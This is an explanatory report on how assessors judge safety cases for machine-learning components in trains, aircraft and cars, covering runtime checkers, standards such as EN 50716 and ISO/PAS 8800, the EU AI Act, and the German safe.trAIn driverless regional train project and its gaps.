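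A computer with one megabyte of memory would then have a flipped bit about once in 170 flying hours. If 6,000 aircraft each carried one such computer and flew ten hours a day, the fleet would have about 360 flipped bits a day. Checks may correct nearly all of them, or most may fall in parts of the memory that do not matter. These possibilities imply very different coverage, and an investigator cannot tell from one damaged flight which is true.

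## Formal assessment: what standards and assessors accept for machine-learning components

Assessors have to judge a system before it enters service, mainly by examining its safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They look for steps in the argument that do not follow and for evidence too weak to support the claims.

Much of the assessment of ordinary railway software consists of checking compliance with a standard, but machine learning does not fit that procedure. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software published in November 2023, rates AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at every SIL from 1 to 4. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), a report from the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland, explains that developers may still use them if they can justify it for their particular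 application. A learned model also does not meet many of the standard's requirements for documents and development activities, so developers would have to justify those departures too. Approval then depends on the argument in the safety case.

### A safety case for a learned sensor and its checkers

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A claim such as "the vehicle is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For each division, the developer must also add a side claim to explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

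One template covers a sensor that uses machine learning, such as a camera with an object detector. It has three claims: the sensor performs well enough, its checkers detect when the system is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe, and a recovery action such as slowing down or stopping brings it back in time. A side claim is that these three together keep the system safe. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the structure unremarkable and the side claim the real difficulty.

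Their calculation for a group of sensors illustrates why. If five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority of them will detect 99.1%. But suppose all five miss the 2% of objects that are of a kind missing from the training data, while each sensor still misses 10% overall. The majority then misses about 2.5% of objects instead of 0.9%. Each sensor still performs as claimed, but the side claim that they are independent is false.

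The template keeps machine learning out of the checkers because the checkers need stronger evidence than the sensor does, and a learned checker might be impossible to verify. The recovery actions also use conventional software, so established engineering methods can support the claim about recovery. For example, a test bench can show that a light sensor stops a drone from flying in the dark.

It is harder to find evidence for checkers that look for subtler trouble. In one method, a neural network learns to output a confidence value *c* along with its prediction *P*. During training, the developers score the mixture

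*cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*,

where *T* is the correct answer. If the network gives a real pedestrian a score of 0.3 and sets *c* to 0.5, the mixture is 0.65, which is closer to the correct value of 1. Admitting doubt thus reduces the network's error, but a penalty for low confidence stops it from doing so all the time. The value of *c* is not a probability, so developers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and do it again whenever the model changes. The check is also part of the model it is supposed to check, so Bloomfield and colleagues call for another one outside it.

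That second check might alter the most influential parts of an image at random and count how often the answer stays the same. If 85 of 100 altered copies still give "pedestrian", the confidence is 0.85. This reveals fragile answers but may miss unfamiliar objects, because the network may give the same wrong answer for every copy. Bloomfield and colleagues think testing such checks will probably take more varied data than testing the sensor, and possibly a larger amount. A checker for unfamiliar situations needs examples of situations that the developers did not think to include in training.

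Developers are also supposed to record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and answer them with further claims and evidence. Examples from workshops with outside experts include a checker that takes too long, or one that intervenes so readily that it makes the wider system unsafe. The delay in Perception Simplex, which was longer than its guarantee assumed, would be a defeater of the first kind.

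### Evidence about the checker or about the model

A developer can ask an assessor to trust the checker and ignore how the learned component works. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269, 2021) sets out this route for aircraft. ASTM, an American standards organisation, first issued it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition is still current. It presents runtime assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance", the evidence gathered while developing a function. It applies to functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf ones. The protective parts must meet the design assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment. A learned controller can therefore remain unrated, while the checker and the backup controller need full evidence.

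The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a different approach, called learning assurance, which requires evidence about the learned component itself. Developers have to show that their data represent the conditions of use, that they controlled the training process, and that the model performs well on data not used in training. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Röhrig concludes that the paper's acceptance criteria do not transfer directly to driverless trains, where the system's task is more demanding and more safety-critical.

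The main argument for relying on a checker is that nobody then has to establish how well the training worked. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend checkers to reduce the trust needed in machine learning. They think some vision models may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for vehicle safety. Evidence about data and training is also hard to convert into a failure rate. For example, a developer may show that 99.5% of the labels in a dataset are correct, but there is no accepted formula for calculating the number of missed pedestrians from that figure.

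The argument for examining the model is that a sufficient checker may not exist. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that checking behaviour is not feasible where its safe limits are hard to define. Verifying that a road is empty, for instance, may require perception as good as the model's. The model's quality still matters even when the checker is excellent, because a poor model will keep triggering the recovery action.

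A safety case can combine evidence about the learned component with evidence about its checker. Suppose a function may fail on at most one demand in 100,000. If the component has no reliability rating, the assessor must allow for it failing every time, so the checker may miss at most one failure in 100,000. If there is convincing evidence that the component fails on at most one demand in 100, the checker may miss one failure in 1,000. The developers must then measure the checker's misses on the inputs that defeat the component, since those may be hard for the checker too. Bloomfield and colleagues combine the evidence in this way, with separate cases for the sensor and its checkers.

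### International standards and the EU AI Act

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also covers both approaches, with methods for using AI inside a safety function and for using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. A conventional checker beside a learned controller is an example of the second. The report's successor, the technical specification TS 22440, keeps the same scope, according to BSI, the British standards body. It gives specific details on machine learning and considers how security threats can affect safety. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in 2026, and comments closed on 11 April.

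ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes its four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Each phase produces evidence for an assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the safety requirements the AI must meet, so developers have to set and defend their own.

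TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first ISO/PAS 8800 certification in August 2026. The certification covers the management processes of a research and development centre at Dongfeng, a Chinese carmaker. Such a certificate is evidence that an organisation follows orderly processes, but it includes no error rate for any of the organisation's models.

The EU's AI Act of June 2024 classifies AI systems by risk. As adopted, it treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs a third-party assessment. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A conventional checker is not an AI system, so this classification does not apply to it. The model it checks may still be high-risk if its failure could endanger someone despite the checker. For trains, aircraft and cars, the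 Act mostly works indirectly, by obliging the European Commission to take its requirements into account in future rules for those sectors.

The classification can be uncertain. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes a Deutsche Bahn robot that photographs the undersides of trains, and a planned model that would find defects in the images. At the end of 2024 there was no agreement on whether the system was high-risk. This uncertainty made little difference to the safety work, because the project's list of hazards already included the requirements for high-risk systems. Walter and Hegemann also found that the Act had too little technical detail to support a safety argument.

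### safe.trAIn: replacing the driver's eyes

The German project safe.trAIn tried to build a complete argument of this kind for a driverless regional train. Unlike driverless metros, which run on closed tracks, a regional train may meet people, fallen trees or cars. From January 2022 to March 2025, 16 partners, including Siemens, research institutes and three TÜV inspection companies, worked on a system to detect people and large obstacles on the track. They wanted to show how a safety case could work, not to get a finished product approved.

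EU railway rules allow three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with an existing one, or estimating the risk explicitly (Walter and Hegemann). The project compared its system with a human driver. The resulting target is a probability of failure on demand of about 1%, so the system may miss about one obstacle in 100 (Zeller, 2025, *safe.trAIn*).

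Regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, so this target is less lax than it seems beside the SIL targets. If a train met an obstacle every 10,000 hours, a 1% miss rate would mean one missed obstacle per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band. The figure depends on how well the developers know the driver's performance and the frequency of obstacles. Zeller based the target partly on an earlier German study, ATO-Risk, but Röhrig found that study's risk analysis only partly applicable to the project. The target also ignores false alarms, so a system that reported an obstacle everywhere would meet it.

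*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes a design with cameras, LiDAR and several detectors, some using AI and some not. A fusion program combines their results. For some decisions it accepts an object that any one detector reports, and for others it requires several to agree. If two detectors each miss 10% of obstacles independently, accepting either one's report cuts the misses to 1%, the target. Requiring both to agree would raise the misses to 19%, though with fewer false alarms. But if a shared weakness makes both miss the same 3% of obstacles, no way of combining them will meet the target.

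The design includes several checkers. One tests whether the fusion program's output satisfies conditions that should always hold. Another checks the object list for implausible changes, such as a break in an object's track from one moment to the next. A third checks for things outside the system's specified operating conditions, and in a demonstration it detected a shopping trolley and a signal box.

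For each of the safety case's five parts, the table shows what the project did and the gaps that Röhrig, Zeller and Schnitzer identified.

| Part of the argument | What the project did | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Development process | Worked through 22 known problems with AI | No sufficient evidence for four of them |
| Redundancy | Designed detection paths with and without AI | Did not build the dissimilar paths |
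| Reasons for the model's answers | Mapped which parts of an image influenced an answer | Interpretation is subjective |
| Testing | Used real and computer-generated scenes | Doubtful whether the tests were representative or numerous enough |
| Checking in operation | Studied ways to detect unfamiliar objects | Did not apply methods for detecting gradual changes in the data |

The list of 22 problems comes from the method *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). For each problem, such as inaccurate labels or lack of robustness, the developers work out what it means for their train, set a requirement they can verify, and collect evidence that they have met it. For a regional train, robustness includes coping with fog and heavy rain, which hardly matter to a vehicle inside a factory. Zeller and Schnitzer warn that such lists may be incomplete. Setting the thresholds takes expert judgement,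 because it is often unclear how much a problem affects the safety of the whole system.

Zeller and Schnitzer consider 17 of the problems manageable with existing methods, tests, reviews or documentation. They set one aside as irrelevant, reasoning that obstacles such as human beings will not change significantly during a train's lifetime. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four: differences between computer-generated and real images, unreliability in rare situations, the model's uncertainty, and changes in the data over time. These include some of the main reasons for having a checker. Meller and colleagues present handling uncertainty as a core principle of the design, but Zeller describes it as only partly implemented.

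The evidence about why the model produces its results is also open to dispute. The developers calculated which parts of an image most influenced a result and compared them with the track or object that should have influenced it. In a related test, the concepts "vehicle" and "human on rail" had identical scores for the model's "obstacle" class. Zeller took this to mean that the model was relying on a context common to both. If so, it might miss an obstacle in an unusual setting.

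### What the assessors found

The assessors judged the general method promising but did not find the safety case convincing. Röhrig reports that early tests showed detection was not yet good enough for the intended use, though he gives no figures. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* says the system also failed to reach its required range of 600 m. A shorter range means the train must travel more slowly. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 600 m to stop from about 125 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. With a range of 300 m, it would have to stay below 88 km/h.

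A more basic gap was that nobody knew whether the combined system was better than its components. The template by Bloomfield and colleagues depends on the side claim that it is. Meller and colleagues list only AI-based detectors in the system that the project tested, so the tests could not show how much a conventional detector would have helped. A developer could easily overlook this gap because the design documents describe both kinds of detector, so it is especially useful for an assessor to check whether the system that was built matches the one the argument assumes.

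The project also did not examine whether its training software was suitable for safety work. A model gets its behaviour from this software rather than from a programmer, and TÜV NORD points out that an error in it can cause a fault in the model that is harder to discover.

Röhrig also describes an addition to the railway safety report that the project called "Section 2½". It covers dangerous failures that developers have found in tests but cannot correct, often because retraining the model to fix one mistake may cause others. The safety case must then explain why the remaining failure is acceptable or how a checker will contain it.

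Retraining a model also changes the evidence for its safety. The project built an automated process that reruns tests and updates the affected parts of the safety case after each change to the model. This reduces the work of assessing a new version, but it cannot replace the reviews and expert judgements that some claims depend on.

The TÜV companies were partners in the project, so they were less independent than outside assessors, but their reports are more critical than Siemens Mobility's. In the Siemens report, Meller and colleagues emphasise that the assessors found the approach plausible, and say that the project successfully validated its technical concepts in realistic test scenarios. The two accounts are compatible if "validated" refers to the methods, but someone who read only the Siemens report could get too favourable an impression of the detector.

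Röhrig and TÜV NORD agree that assessing machine learning depends less on checking compliance and more on expert judgement of the particular case. An assessor can therefore notice weaknesses that no standard mentions, but two competent assessors may reach different conclusions, especially where the developers chose their own thresholds.

Siemens Mobility is also taking part in AutomatedTrain, a project that uses no AI for obstacle detection. Its trains drive themselves only between their parking tracks and the places where they enter or leave service. This job is narrower than running a regional service, which makes the safety argument easier but means the project does not show that conventional methods could have met safe.trAIn's goals.

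An assessor can ask for better evidence of the 1% target but cannot supply it. By the formula for operating records, showing that the target is met with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent encounters with obstacles and no misses. The project's real tests included approaches to dummy people and cars at a railway site in Berlin. A team could stage 300 of these fairly quickly, but they would not be independent, because they would share the same track and background. A model that recognised those dummies every time might still miss a person in a ditch or a tree across the rails.

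Zeller and Schnitzer suggest running the system in "shadow mode", in which it monitors the track during normal service while a driver remains in control. At a rate of one obstacle per 10,000 hours, 300 encounters would take 3 million hours, or six years for 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year.
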